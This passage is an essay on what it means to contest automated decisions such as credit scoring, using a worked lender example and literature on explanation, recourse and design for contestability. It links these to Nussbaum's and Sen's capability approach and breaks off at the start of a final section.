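# Contesting automated decisions and control over one's environment

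## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software produces about a particular person, whether or not a human confirms it. Banks use such decisions to grant or refuse loans, public agencies to set benefits, employers to choose whom to interview, and delivery and ride-hailing platforms to assign work. A decision is solely automated if no human has real influence on the outcome. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the outcome.

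To contest a decision is to present reasons against it to someone who must consider them and has the power to change it. A decision is contestable if the people it affects can do that. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest some solely automated decisions, and Australia made contestability one of the eight principles of its AI ethics framework in 2019. Contestability is of practical interest because software makes mistakes and somebody has to catch them. It is also of philosophical interest, because a person who cannot challenge the decisions that settle their credit, income or work may have lost what the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls control over one's environment, both as a citizen and as someone with a living to earn. Whether they have lost it depends largely on what contesting is, and people also use the word for several quite different things.

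### From data to consequence

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with a simple formula:

score = 400 + 0.1 × monthly income − 40 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. One applicant earns 2,700 a month and has missed one payment, which gives 400 + 270 − 40 = 630, so she should get the loan. But the lender's file lists her income as 2,100. The software computes 400 + 210 − 40 = 570, and the lender turns her down.

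The decision to refuse her started with data, and she controls only the part she wrote on the form. The rest comes from employers, banks, credit agencies and public registers. As Freiesleben, Meding and König point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), this data can contain errors she doesn't notice, such as a new job missing from the file, a duplicate entry in the credit history, or a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

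The next step is scoring. In this example the lender's own analysts wrote the formula, but real lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, so one firm calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The German agency SCHUFA publishes a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria, and advertises that consumers and companies now see the same number. According to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), investigations have since found that the agency also works with scores that consumers do not see. Someone who checks her published score may therefore be checking a different number from the one used in the decision.

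The lender alone sets the threshold. If it had chosen 560 instead of 600, it would have approved the applicant even with the wrong income on file. The lender also decides what happens after a low score, which could be a refusal, a higher interest rate or a review by an employee. A review is only meaningful if the employee has the information and authority to change the result.

Some notation helps locate an error in this chain. Let $x$ stand for the true facts about a person and $\tilde{x}$ for the facts on file. Let $p$ be the real probability that someone with given facts repays, $\hat{p}$ the model's estimate of it, and $\tau$ the threshold. The lender approves if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, but by its own standards it should approve if $p(x) > \tau$. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable when these two results differ because the file or the model is wrong.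 Even when both are right, a lender can turn away someone who would have repaid, because a person with a low probability of repaying may still repay. They call that decision normatively contestable, though usually nobody can prove at the time that the person would have repaid. The threshold $\tau$ is the lender's choice, rather than an estimate, of how many mistakes to accept and of which kind.

### Explanation and recourse

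An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, but even a true one may do little to help the affected person contest it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes the question "Why this decision?", which an explanation answers, from "Was it correct?", which a challenge addresses. In Stewart's example, a lender tells an applicant that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. She understands the refusal but still cannot verify the data, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, whereas the affected person directs the inquiry in a challenge.

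How far an explanation helps depends on details of wording that the decision-maker controls. The commonest kind in machine learning is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Several are true of the invented applicant at once:

| Monthly income | Missed payments | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 (on file) | 1 | 570 | refused |
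| 2,100 | 0 | 610 | approved |
| 2,400 | 1 | 600 | approved |
| 2,700 (true) | 1 | 630 | approved |

A counterfactual explanation exposes a mistake in a person's record only if it happens to concern the faulty entry, and such errors tend to be random. Huang and Grote (2026) make this point in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* with a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio the bank has got wrong. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan without her missed payment, she will never find the error. If it tells her that she needed 300 more a month, she may take that as advice. She will see at once that something is off only if the bank states the income she needed, at least 2,400. For this kind of case, Huang and Grote propose a remedy that requires no machine learning, which is for the bank to show people the record and ask whether it is right.

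Recourse is what a decision subject could change about themselves to get a different outcome next time, with the rule left as it is. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as an optimisation problem for scores that, like the invented one, add up weighted inputs. Given a person with features $x$ and a fixed rule $f$ that turns them down, find the action $a$ that solves

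$$\min_a \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

This is the easiest change that flips the outcome, among the changes in $A(x)$ that the person can make. Nobody can become younger, so the set excludes a change of age. If no change in the set flips the outcome, the rule offers that person no recourse. Otherwise, the lender can list the changes that do. In an illustrative list by Ustun and colleagues, a rejected applicant could cut the number of credit cards from five to three, or reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

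The invented applicant cannot undo a payment she has already missed, so the calculation's advice is to earn 300 more a month. That advice is correct for the income on file but absurd for her, because she already earns 600 more than that. If she found a job at 3,000 and the lender kept using the old figure, she would still score 570.

Recourse assumes that the decision was right and that the person must change their circumstances to get a better one, whereas someone contesting a decision suspects that their circumstances already justify a better outcome. Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns a future decision and assumes cooperation, while contesting concerns a past decision and is adversarial. The two also require different information. A list of recourse options leaves out race, sex and age because people cannot change them at will, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to ask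 about exactly those features. A lender could therefore give good advice on how to qualify next year without providing anything that would help someone challenge this year's refusal.

### Objection, compensation and the challenge itself

A person who objects or opts out is refusing the automated process itself. The applicant can ask for a loan officer in place of the formula without claiming that 570 is the wrong number. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on the scholar Sarra to say that contesting is more than opposing automation or voicing an opinion. It engages with the substance of the decision, so it requires arguments, information to build them from, and someone who has to answer them.

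Compensation pays for harm afterwards. If the refusal cost the applicant her deposit on a flat, a court might order the lender to repay it, but the file could still list her income as 2,100. In law, "recourse" often means righting a wrong, for instance through compensation, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller note in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). The Australian government's discussion paper on AI ethics used "recourse mechanisms" for avenues of appeal. Ustun and colleagues use "recourse" in neither sense.

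To contest the refusal, the applicant tells someone at the lender that the record is wrong and shows them a payslip. That person has to consider both and can change the result. Her position is strong because she uses the lender's own rule, so to resist, the lender would have to cast doubt on that rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the decision rule is correct and a person's true values would reverse the outcome, the decision is epistemically contestable. The second condition matters as much as the first. If she had really earned 2,300, the file would still have been wrong, but the correct score would have been 590 and the refusal would have stood.

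Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first for a person to count as able to contest. This standard seems sensible, because people subject to a decision rarely have the evidence that would settle the matter, and a review exists partly to get it.

### Four targets of a challenge

A person can contest an automated decision by challenging the data, how the rule was applied, the rule itself, or the authority to make the decision this way at all. A data error, such as a wrong income figure, is the easiest to contest, which can make contesting a decision look like clerical work.

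In another version of the example, the applicant really does earn 2,100, and the one payment she missed was due during a hospital stay. Her file is accurate, so there is nothing to correct in it. But if the lender's written policy disregards payments missed while in hospital, the lender has misapplied its own rule, and the software should have computed 610.

In *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue that explaining a system's inner logic does not show whether the system followed the relevant rules, and that a procedure for contesting a decision should check afterwards whether that particular decision did. They want organisations to write down in advance, in a formal language, the conditions that every decision must meet. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt.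 The airline convinced the German competition authority that the cheaper fare classes were about to sell out and that prices within each class were comparable to earlier years. A programmer can write tests for both, such as whether a fare is within 30 per cent of the five-year average for the same route and day.

Such a check needs records of the inputs, the surrounding circumstances and the software version used that day. Aler Tubella and colleagues concede that it works best where the regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world. It only tests the decision against the stated rule, so it doesn't help a person who objects to the rule itself.

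That is the applicant's position if the lender's policy makes no exception for illness. Her score of 570 is then correct under the rule, and she has to argue that the rule is bad, or at least bad for her, because a payment missed in hospital is poor evidence of how someone handles debt. Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like her hospital stay overruling evidence. She can accept that the decision was right on the evidence the lender considered and still argue that it is wrong once the hospital stay is included. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with the best possible model at each stage, considering more evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice no lender has a tested model of hospital stays, so the applicant must persuade a person that hers matters enough to change the decision, and the outcome depends on negotiation.

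People can also challenge a rule on statistical grounds. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, and different choices yield models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, but thirty of a hundred such models, drawn at random, would have approved her. If her data are correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model, Freiesleben and colleagues estimate the chance that the decision is epistemically wrong at 30 per cent or more, the smaller of the shares approving and refusing her. They count this among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal, which seems too generous. The bound is a good reason to reopen a case, but it cannot show on its own that a refusal is more likely wrong than right, because the smaller of two shares never exceeds one half.

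Sometimes the rule changes under people's feet. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed case reports that consumer advice centres had gathered between March and May 2026, around the time SCHUFA changed its scoring system. Some consumers reported marked drops in their score although their behaviour had not recognisably changed. If their files were accurate, correcting data gets them nowhere, and their complaint concerns the new formula. (Advice centres mostly hear from people with a problem, so the reports establish that this happens and leave open how often.)

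The last target of contestation is the authority to decide this way. The applicant might argue that no lender should decide a home loan with a two-input formula, however well it predicts. This resembles objection, but she is giving reasons to end the practice for everyone rather than asking for different treatment for herself.

Real disputes raise the same issues. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 cases and sorts what people contested into five groups. The first is a system's outputs, including faulty data and misapplied rules. The second is its design, as with the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, which treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The third and fourth, the context of use and the institution's practices, mainly concern authority. In 2020, for example, British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had assigned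 their A-level grades. The fifth, infrastructure such as data centres, involves no decision about a particular person. Pi and colleagues also found that people start by contesting one unfair outcome and typically go on to contest the design and the organisation behind it.

What a person contests determines who has to hear the challenge. A clerk with access to the file can correct an income figure but cannot rewrite the formula or lower the threshold. If the objection is that lenders should not make decisions this way at all, the power to act on it may lie with a court or a parliament. A complaints desk that handles only data errors therefore allows one kind of challenge and excludes the other three.

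### From discovery to resolution

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, breaks an idealised challenge into six steps. For the invented applicant they would run as follows.

1. Harm discovery: the system produces a refusal and the applicant learns of it.
2. Explanation: she asks why, and hears that her income was decisive.
3. Consideration: she weighs that answer together with anything else she can find out, and decides whether a challenge is worth making.
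4. Her argument: she sends the payslip and asks for a new decision.
5. The reply: the lender's side may defend the result with reasons of its own.
6. Resolution: someone rules on the dispute, and either the refusal stands or something changes, in her case or in the system.

The fifth step involves a justification, which Diakopoulos distinguishes from an explanation. Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant. The explanation is that her debts exceed a set share of her income. The justification is that lending above this limit would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy and leave her with debt she cannot afford. She can dispute the explanation on factual grounds, for instance by arguing that the bank's figure for her debts is wrong. Or she can accept the facts and dispute the norm by arguing that a principle of fair lending should outweigh the bank's narrow limit. Challenges to data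 are factual, challenges to authority are normative, and the hospital stay example has elements of both.

Diakopoulos describes the whole exchange as an argument between a person and an AI system, in which the system justifies the decision at the fifth step. Software can produce a justification, but the lender is accountable for the loan decision. Diakopoulos agrees that the system should not judge the dispute.

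Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no evidence to test it against, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a forum that has no standards for success, or win without anything being corrected. In a survey of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, Stewart found that people with at least some access to evidence obtained a favourable outcome in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, and people with none did in 1 of 11. The gap is hard to interpret. Stewart says it is almost certainly due to selection, and one researcher coded all the cases. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, and such plaintiffs probably had better cases to begin with.

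The tidy sequence was rare in the cases that Pi and colleagues studied, because an institution's response usually set off new demands. One dispute, over the formula Idaho used to set disability care budgets under Medicaid, the American public health programme, went on for fourteen years. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered a replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it when the study appeared. The disputes in the study all drew press coverage or reached a court. Incident databases do not record problems such as a wrong income figure corrected over the telephone, so the sample leans towards long and bitter disputes.

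### An end or a means

People who accept all these distinctions can still disagree about what contestability is for. Lyons and colleagues studied this question through responses to Australia's 2019 consultation on its AI ethics framework. The draft included a principle that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process to challenge its "use or output". The government published 116 submissions, and Lyons and colleagues coded by theme the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies.

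Respondents disagreed on whether contestability is an end or a means. Some treated it as a principle in itself, and a couple of them tied it to democracy because they thought power over other people's lives should be open to challenge. Others saw it as part of accountability or fairness, or as a tool for exercising autonomy. Respondents agreed more that contestability protects individuals against organisations with more power and information, and most pictured the procedures that already exist for human decisions, with a human reviewer. Many wanted wider grounds for challenge than "use or output", including training data, decision rules and effects on whole groups. Several wanted to allow class actions, or let others bring a challenge on a person's behalf.

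The disagreement matters in practice. Lyons and colleagues observe that if contestability is only a means, a decision-maker can replace it with another tool that serves the same principle. A lender whose principle is transparency could tell the applicant that her income was decisive and consider the matter closed, leaving her income on file as 2,100. The submissions are weak evidence of public opinion, since most came from universities and companies and very few came from the people whom automated decisions harm most.

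### Designing systems that people can contest

Most respondents in Australia thought of contesting as something that happens after a decision. Alfrink and colleagues argue that this is too late to start. To them, a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, beginning with its design. From a review of 19 papers, they assembled a framework of five features a system should have and six practices its developers should follow.

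At the invented lender, built-in safeguards might include a second, independent system that checks each refusal and passes disagreements to a human. Interactive control would let a loan officer override the score or add the hospital stay to the data. Explanations would cover why the lender thinks the result is a good one, and a log would preserve the inputs and the rule used on the day of the decision. A channel for human review would put the applicant in touch with someone who has the authority to change the decision. Tools for scrutiny, mainly documentation, would let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

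The six practices cover the work around the system. Before building anything, developers assess its likely effects and make contestability a condition for accepting the product. They then bring in the people it will affect to argue over what to measure and how, an approach that Alfrink and colleagues call agonistic because it allows for conflict. They test during development, and after launch they monitor the results and treat appeals as a sign that something needs fixing. They train the people who work with the system or are subject to it. They also give outside bodies such as public agencies and civil society groups a part in oversight at every stage.

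Most of the features help a person correct the data or the application of the rule. The practices also help people challenge the rule itself, because an argument about whether to penalise missed payments at all is much easier to win before the formula exists. Huang and Grote think that this stretches the concept of contesting too far. For them, whether a lender may use a model on the whole population is a question of justification, which requires expert evidence about the model's reliability, whereas a single applicant who has been refused needs different information. They are right about that difference, but it does not follow that only the applicant is contesting, since people do give reasons against rules and whole systems, and sometimes win.

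Alfrink and colleagues proposed the framework but left testing it to later work. Many of the papers it draws on describe measures that nobody had tried. The framework also assumes that a human has time to step in, which is true for a loan decision but not for decisions a self-driving car makes in traffic.

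## What control over one's environment means

Control over one's environment is the last item on Nussbaum's list of ten things that every person should be able to do or be. The list belongs to the capability approach, a way of judging how well people live and how just their society is by what each person is really able to do. The economist Amartya Sen began the approach, and Nussbaum turned it into a partial theory of justice. Both think that average income is a misleading measure because it doesn't show how the worst-off are doing, and that satisfaction is misleading because people who have long gone without something often stop wanting it.

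### Real opportunities

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to do or be that thing. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) borrows Sen's example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both are equally short of food, but only the one who fasts could eat. She wants governments to secure the capability and let each person decide whether to use it, with a few exceptions such as compulsory schooling for children.

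The distinction also applies to contesting a decision. The applicant at the invented lender has the capability if she could get someone there to consider her payslip, even if she chooses to try another bank instead.

Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities, which are developed traits and skills, from combined capabilities, which are those skills together with the political, social and economic conditions for using them. Citizens who have learned to argue about politics but live under censorship have the internal capability for free speech but not the combined one. An applicant who can read a credit file and write a clear letter is in much the same position if nobody at the lender opens the letter. If the lender runs a proper review desk but the applicant can't understand her refusal notice, she has neither the internal nor the combined capability in Nussbaum's terms.

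Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a society has secured a right only when people are able to exercise it. In many countries women have a nominal right to take part in politics, but some of them face violence if they leave the house. By this standard, a statute that gives people a right to contest automated decisions has not secured that right until they are able to exercise it.

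Nussbaum argues that fundamental entitlements do not bind only the state, which matters here because lenders, employers and platforms are mostly private companies. She contrasts the United States Constitution, which mostly lists things the state may not do, with the Indian one, which typically states what citizens have a right to. She favors the Indian approach, which readers have usually taken to cover obstacles that private parties create. Government still has the duty to remove those obstacles, so a bank's failure to answer letters becomes a matter of basic justice because the state allows it.

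### The two parts of the tenth capability

The tenth capability has a political and a material part, which Nussbaum words almost identically in 2003 and 2011.

- **Political:** "being able to participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life". Nussbaum includes a right to political participation and protection for free speech and free association.
- **Material:** being able to own land and movable goods, with the same property rights as other people; a right to look for work on equal terms; and freedom from unwarranted search and seizure. On the job, people should be able to "work as a human being", which means using practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with fellow workers.

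Nussbaum doesn't mention loans or benefits here, and she includes no right to an explanation or an appeal. The material part is also narrower than its title. It gives people a right to look for a job but doesn't guarantee that they get one, and being able to own a home doesn't entitle them to a mortgage. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a person has lost anything on the list. The wording about equal terms is the most helpful to someone affected by a decision. If hiring software discards an application because of a namesake's court record, the applicant is not looking for work on equal terms with people whose records are correct.

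Two other items on the list matter here because Nussbaum thinks they run through all the rest. One is practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life and reflect on it. The other is affiliation, which includes being treated as someone of equal worth. She says that people who are well fed but have no say in their health and nutrition are being looked after like infants. That remark is closer to the complaint of someone facing a decision they cannot contest than anything in the tenth capability.

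### The threshold

Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring every citizen above an ample threshold in all ten areas. Neither money nor a surplus in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. She considers such a shortfall a wrong that nobody in a fully just society would have to bear, not merely a large loss to weigh against benefits elsewhere. If the threshold includes being able to contest certain decisions, a benefits agency cannot excuse the lack of an appeal by the money it saves on staff, and paying those affected would not make up for it either.

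It matters whether an appeal would belong to the political or the material part of the capability. Nussbaum requires equality in political entitlements, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them even if half were plenty. For material conditions, she thinks an ample amount may be enough, and she doubts that dignity requires everyone to have the same housing. Suppose a bank lets its wealthy customers talk to a reviewer with full authority and gives everyone else a slower but adequate procedure. This arrangement is unjust if a hearing is like a vote, but it may be acceptable if a hearing is like housing. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since the material part also requires equal property rights and equal terms in looking for work.

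Critics can fairly object that nobody knows where the threshold lies. Nussbaum replies that she keeps the items on her list abstract on purpose, so that each country's citizens, legislature and courts can specify them in light of its history, aiming for a level that is ambitious but not utopian. This is a reasonable division of labour between philosophy and politics, but it means nobody can tell from the list alone whether a six-week wait for a human reviewer leaves a person above or below the threshold.

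### Who gets to write the list

The other common objection is that the list is paternalistic, because a philosopher is telling the whole world what a decent life contains. Nussbaum answers that the list is open to revision, that people can accept it for political purposes without giving up their religion or philosophy, and that believing it is justified doesn't license anyone to intervene in countries that reject it. Her best reply is that she asks governments only to give people capabilities, not to make people use them. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in political life, but they can support everyone's right to vote as long as voting isn't compulsory. Similarly, nobody has to use an opportunity to contest decisions.

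Sen shares most of Nussbaum's concerns but has refused to endorse a list of central entitlements. By her account, he seems to do so out of respect for democratic deliberation. He thinks people should settle such matters for themselves, and that putting forward a list in international debate interferes with this. Nussbaum objects that a conception of justice needs some content, and that praising freedom in general does not supply it because freedoms conflict. For example, rich donors' freedom to finance campaigns reduces the value of other people's votes. At a discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition.

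Nussbaum has the stronger argument about automated decisions. A lender's freedom to turn applicants away without answering to them conflicts with the applicants' own freedom, and somebody has to rank the two. But Sen's worry still applies, because which decisions deserve an appeal is itself a political choice that governs people's lives. A philosopher who made that choice for them would take away some of the control that the tenth capability is meant to protect.

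### Effective freedom and control of the levers

The word "control" suggests doing things directly oneself, which Sen thinks is too narrow a picture of freedom. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he looks at people both as having well-being and as agents with goals of their own, and argues that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. Alkire's *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (2008) summarises agency in Sen's sense as including "effective power as well as direct control". A person has effective power, or effective freedom, if things go as she would choose, whoever has direct control.

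*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) discusses two of Sen's examples. In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she would refuse it, even though they think withholding it lowers her chances of recovery. In the other, police prevent street crime, which serves the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged. In both cases someone else is in control, and Sen says the person's liberty is well served.

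The invented applicant might have effective freedom of this kind. Suppose the lender checked every income figure against tax records before scoring anyone. It would find her true income and approve the loan. She would get the same result as from a successful challenge, without ever learning of the mistake. Anyone who thinks control requires contestability has to explain what she would still be missing.

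Part of the answer lies in a distinction that the philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of overlooking, between getting what one wants and getting it *because* one wants it. Pettit works out what the stronger condition involves. Take an issue with two options, $A$ and $B$. Let $p$ be the option a person prefers, $w$ the attitude towards her of whoever has power over the matter, and $o(p, w)$ the outcome. Her preference is decisive in Pettit's sense if

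$$o(p, w) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in \{A, B\} \text{ and every } w$$

The condition on $p$ means that she would get whichever of $A$ and $B$ she preferred. Sen argues for this explicitly. Without it, a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison. The condition on $w$ means that the outcome does not depend on the goodwill of the powerful. Pettit added this condition, though he thinks Sen's own argument supports it. Without it, people under a master could become free by learning to flatter him. Pettit allows that independence from favour comes in degrees, so the formula describes an ideal.

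The tax-record check meets the condition on $p$, at least for an applicant who wants the lender to use her true income. Whether it comes close to meeting the condition on $w$ depends on why the lender does it. She can rely on the check if the law requires it and someone enforces the law, but if the lender does it out of decency and could stop next month, her freedom depends on the lender's goodwill.

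The formula is hard to apply to loans. If applicants had decisive preferences about the loan itself, every applicant would get one. Sen's early work on liberty concerned choices within what he called a person's "recognised personal sphere", and other people's money falls outside that. More plausibly, an applicant has control when her preferences are decisive over whether the decision rests on true facts and on the rule that the lender claims to follow. She can then have control and still be refused, provided that she is refused for the stated reasons. This reading is an inference from Sen and Pettit, who were writing about liberty and living standards in general.

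Sen's distinction applies differently to Nussbaum's two parts. Other people can do much to protect someone's property or her equal terms in looking for a job. Effective participation in politics is harder to delegate, because it requires her to act herself. A measure of control over one's environment should therefore cover both direct control and effective freedom. Alkire observes that the measures of agency used in development research tend to capture control and miss effective freedom. Counting appeals would have the same flaw, since a lender that rarely makes mistakes would receive few.

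### Income that can stop without warning

Two people can have the same opportunities today but differ in how far they can count on them tomorrow. In *Disadvantage*, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call this reliability "capability security", a concept Nussbaum adopts. Wolff and de-Shalit worked with new immigrant groups in Britain and Israel and found that security about the future mattered enormously to people's ability to use and enjoy everything else on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. An opportunity that may vanish at any moment is worth less even while it lasts, so public policy should provide capabilities in a form that people can rely on.

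Nussbaum illustrates control over one's environment with Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from her brothers gave her options in health and work, but they could demand repayment or turn her out of the house at any time. She could meet the terms of a later loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, by working regularly, and she could even save.

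A courier whose platform can close her account at any moment is in the same position as Vasanti with her brothers' loan. Even before any software acts against her, she is worse off than a colleague who earns the same but whose contract guarantees a month's notice and a review before any dismissal. She cannot sensibly sign a lease or turn down other work on the strength of her income. A reassuring message from the platform would not help, because security in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense depends on reasonable expectations as well as feelings. Nussbaum remarks that a government does not make people secure by bewitching them into believing they are.

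A right to contest is only one way to provide security, and it guards against only some dangers. A hearing protects the courier against mistaken or arbitrary dismissal, but if customers stop ordering food, her income falls and there is no decision to contest. A notice period protects her against sudden loss even if nobody will hear her arguments. Savings or unemployment insurance reduce the hardship of losing income, whatever the cause.

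Nussbaum comes close to discussing contestability in one remark about constitutions. She says a written constitution that is hard to amend can make capabilities more secure, but only if people have adequate access to the courts and good reason to trust the judges. The same reasoning applies to a platform's promise never to close accounts without cause.

Wolff and de-Shalit call a deprivation corrosive if it does particularly large damage in other areas of life, and an advantage fertile if it brings particularly large benefits in other areas. Nussbaum counts access to credit as fertile for Vasanti, because the loan let her stay away from her husband, earn a living and take part in politics. Nussbaum adds that what is fertile varies with the context. Being refused a loan affects most of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list if it keeps someone dependent on a violent partner, but is only a nuisance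 if the loan was for a second car.

### Four hard cases

Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. Nobody may question his decision. The subjects get ample food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals, and they are free to decline any of it. Pettit thinks their prospects are good but they lack the capability, because everything depends on one man's favour. Cohen disagreed, holding that people have access to anything they actually have, however they got it. Pettit adds that the subjects can keep the benefits coming by fawning on the ruler and his family, which makes Cohen's position hard to accept.

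Suppose a benefits system pays everyone more than they would have asked for and accepts no objections. If its operator can end the payments at will, the recipients have the same problem as under the potentate. The operator's discretion causes this problem. If a statute fixed the amounts and an independent auditor enforced it, the recipients would no longer depend on anyone's favour, even if they still could not object. They would still have no say over the amounts, but that is a complaint about political control.

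Suppose two lenders use the same rule and correctly refuse an applicant under it, based on an accurate income figure, but only one hears appeals. The outcome is the same, yet her capabilities differ, because capabilities concern what could happen as well as what does. If the figure had been wrong, only the lender that hears appeals would have learned of the error from her. With the other lender, she has lost protection against an error that did not occur. That is a real loss, though a smaller one than losing a loan she qualified for, and whether it puts her below the threshold depends on what is at stake. Nussbaum says that some freedoms, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, are too trivial for justice to protect. The freedom to contest a refusal of store credit may be one of them, but it is much harder to say that about a refusal of disability care.

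A person can lose control over their environment, in the capability sense, without anyone having done wrong. Suppose hail destroys a farmer's crop. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people or the state, from positive freedom, which is what a person can actually do or achieve. The farmer keeps all of his negative freedom but loses much of his positive freedom. Capability is an idea of the positive kind, so a refused applicant who says that she has lost control has not yet shown that the lender is to blame.

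Unlike the hail that ruins the farmer's crop, an automated decision depends on human choices. Someone chose the threshold of 600 and could choose another, so there is somebody to give reasons to. Sen thinks that people may have special reason to object when others deliberately restrict their freedom, even if another cause would have limited what they can do about as much. He also shows how easily people can mistake the effects of a human arrangement for a natural disaster. Many of the major famines of modern times happened while food was relatively plentiful, sometimes when supply was at its peak, because groups such as landless labourers lost their legal means of getting it. The rules of ownership and exchange had much more to do with these famines than the harvest, which the sufferers might have blamed.

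A person who could appeal but never wishes to still has the capability, like the Amish citizen who never votes. Economists have traditionally held that a person loses nothing when options she would not have chosen are removed. Sen objects that this confuses how free she is with how much her freedom contributes to her well-being. If the lender abolished its appeals desk, she would be less free even if she never noticed.

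But her reasons for not appealing matter. People can adapt their wishes to harsh circumstances, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of very sick people who sincerely report good health. Someone who has written to lenders for years without an answer may say she doesn't care to appeal, and to an observer she looks just like a contented customer. Nussbaum admits that observers usually have to infer a capability from people's use of it, as when she credits Gujarat with political capabilities because turnout there is high. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence of whether people are able to appeal.

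Nussbaum makes an exception to her rule that governments should secure opportunities and leave the rest to choice. A government may not give each citizen a penny, treat those who hand it back with respect and humiliate those who keep it, because it owes everyone respect. If giving a person reasons and listening to hers is part of treating her with respect, a public agency might owe her some of this whether or not she asks. That would support sending reasons with every refusal, but not forcing her to go through an appeal.

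### Capabilities applied to automated systems

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, use the capability approach to judge recourse. They argue that designers should treat recourse as recommending something useful to a particular person, rather than explaining the decision. A recommendation is good if that person has a real opportunity to follow it.

Many programs that generate recourse estimate how hard a change is from how common the new value is in the data, as if it were equally hard for everyone. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien object that people differ in their conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what they can do with the same resources. Someone with depression, for instance, needs more resources to reach the same level of motivation. If the invented applicant really earns 2,100 and looks after a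 small child, she may be unable to earn 300 more a month this year, but may be able to once the child is at school.

They therefore want systems to offer several recommendations that differ in how long they take and what resources they need. Only 16 of the 60 recourse algorithms in a survey they cite aimed for variety. They also call for user studies to find the right number of recommendations, because too many overwhelm people. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on applicants.

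Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also discuss a claim by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that brings recourse close to control. The claim is that people who have recourse can make plans that depend on a decision, because they can expect to obtain it without relying on somebody's discretion. For example, a loan may pay for the car that someone needs for a job that supports her family. But in recourse the lender still controls the rule. If the lender raises its threshold from 600 to 640 while the applicant is working her way up to 2,400 a month, she will need 2,800 by the time she reaches 2,400. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano themselves name changes to the system over time as a problem to solve before recourse can provide this benefit.

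The standard that Sullivan and Verreault-Julien propose for recourse could also apply to contesting. The test would be whether a particular person, given her time, education and circumstances, has a real opportunity to get a wrong decision changed. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien themselves set contesting aside as a separate purpose, and they insist that offering recourse does not exempt a system from other ethical standards.

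The link between contestability and the tenth capability is also an inference. Nussbaum argues that a right on paper is not enough, that private parties can stand in the way of a capability, and that people need to be able to count on what they have. Pettit argues that benefits that someone can withdraw at will fall short of capability, which he connects with domination. It follows that a person who cannot contest an automated decision has lost control over her environment only if the decision affects something the capability covers and nothing else protects her as well as a challenge would. The lender that checks tax records and the courier's notice period both give reason to doubt the second condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar has criticised Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Unequal power is also the best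 reason to doubt such substitutes for a challenge, because in both examples the stronger party runs the protection and the weaker party needs some way to make it keep its word.

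## Whether practical control requires a way to challenge decisions

Practical control over one's environment concerns work, income, credit and housing. The argument that people lose this control when they cannot contest automated decisions has three premises.

1. Automated decisions settle access to work, income, credit and housing.
2. A person has control over these things only if her reasons can affect how the decisions come out.
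3. Someone who did not write the rule and cannot leave has no way to make her reasons count except by challenging the decision.
4. So if she has no way to challenge it, she lacks that control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but none of the premises is true of every automated decision.

### Decisions that settle something

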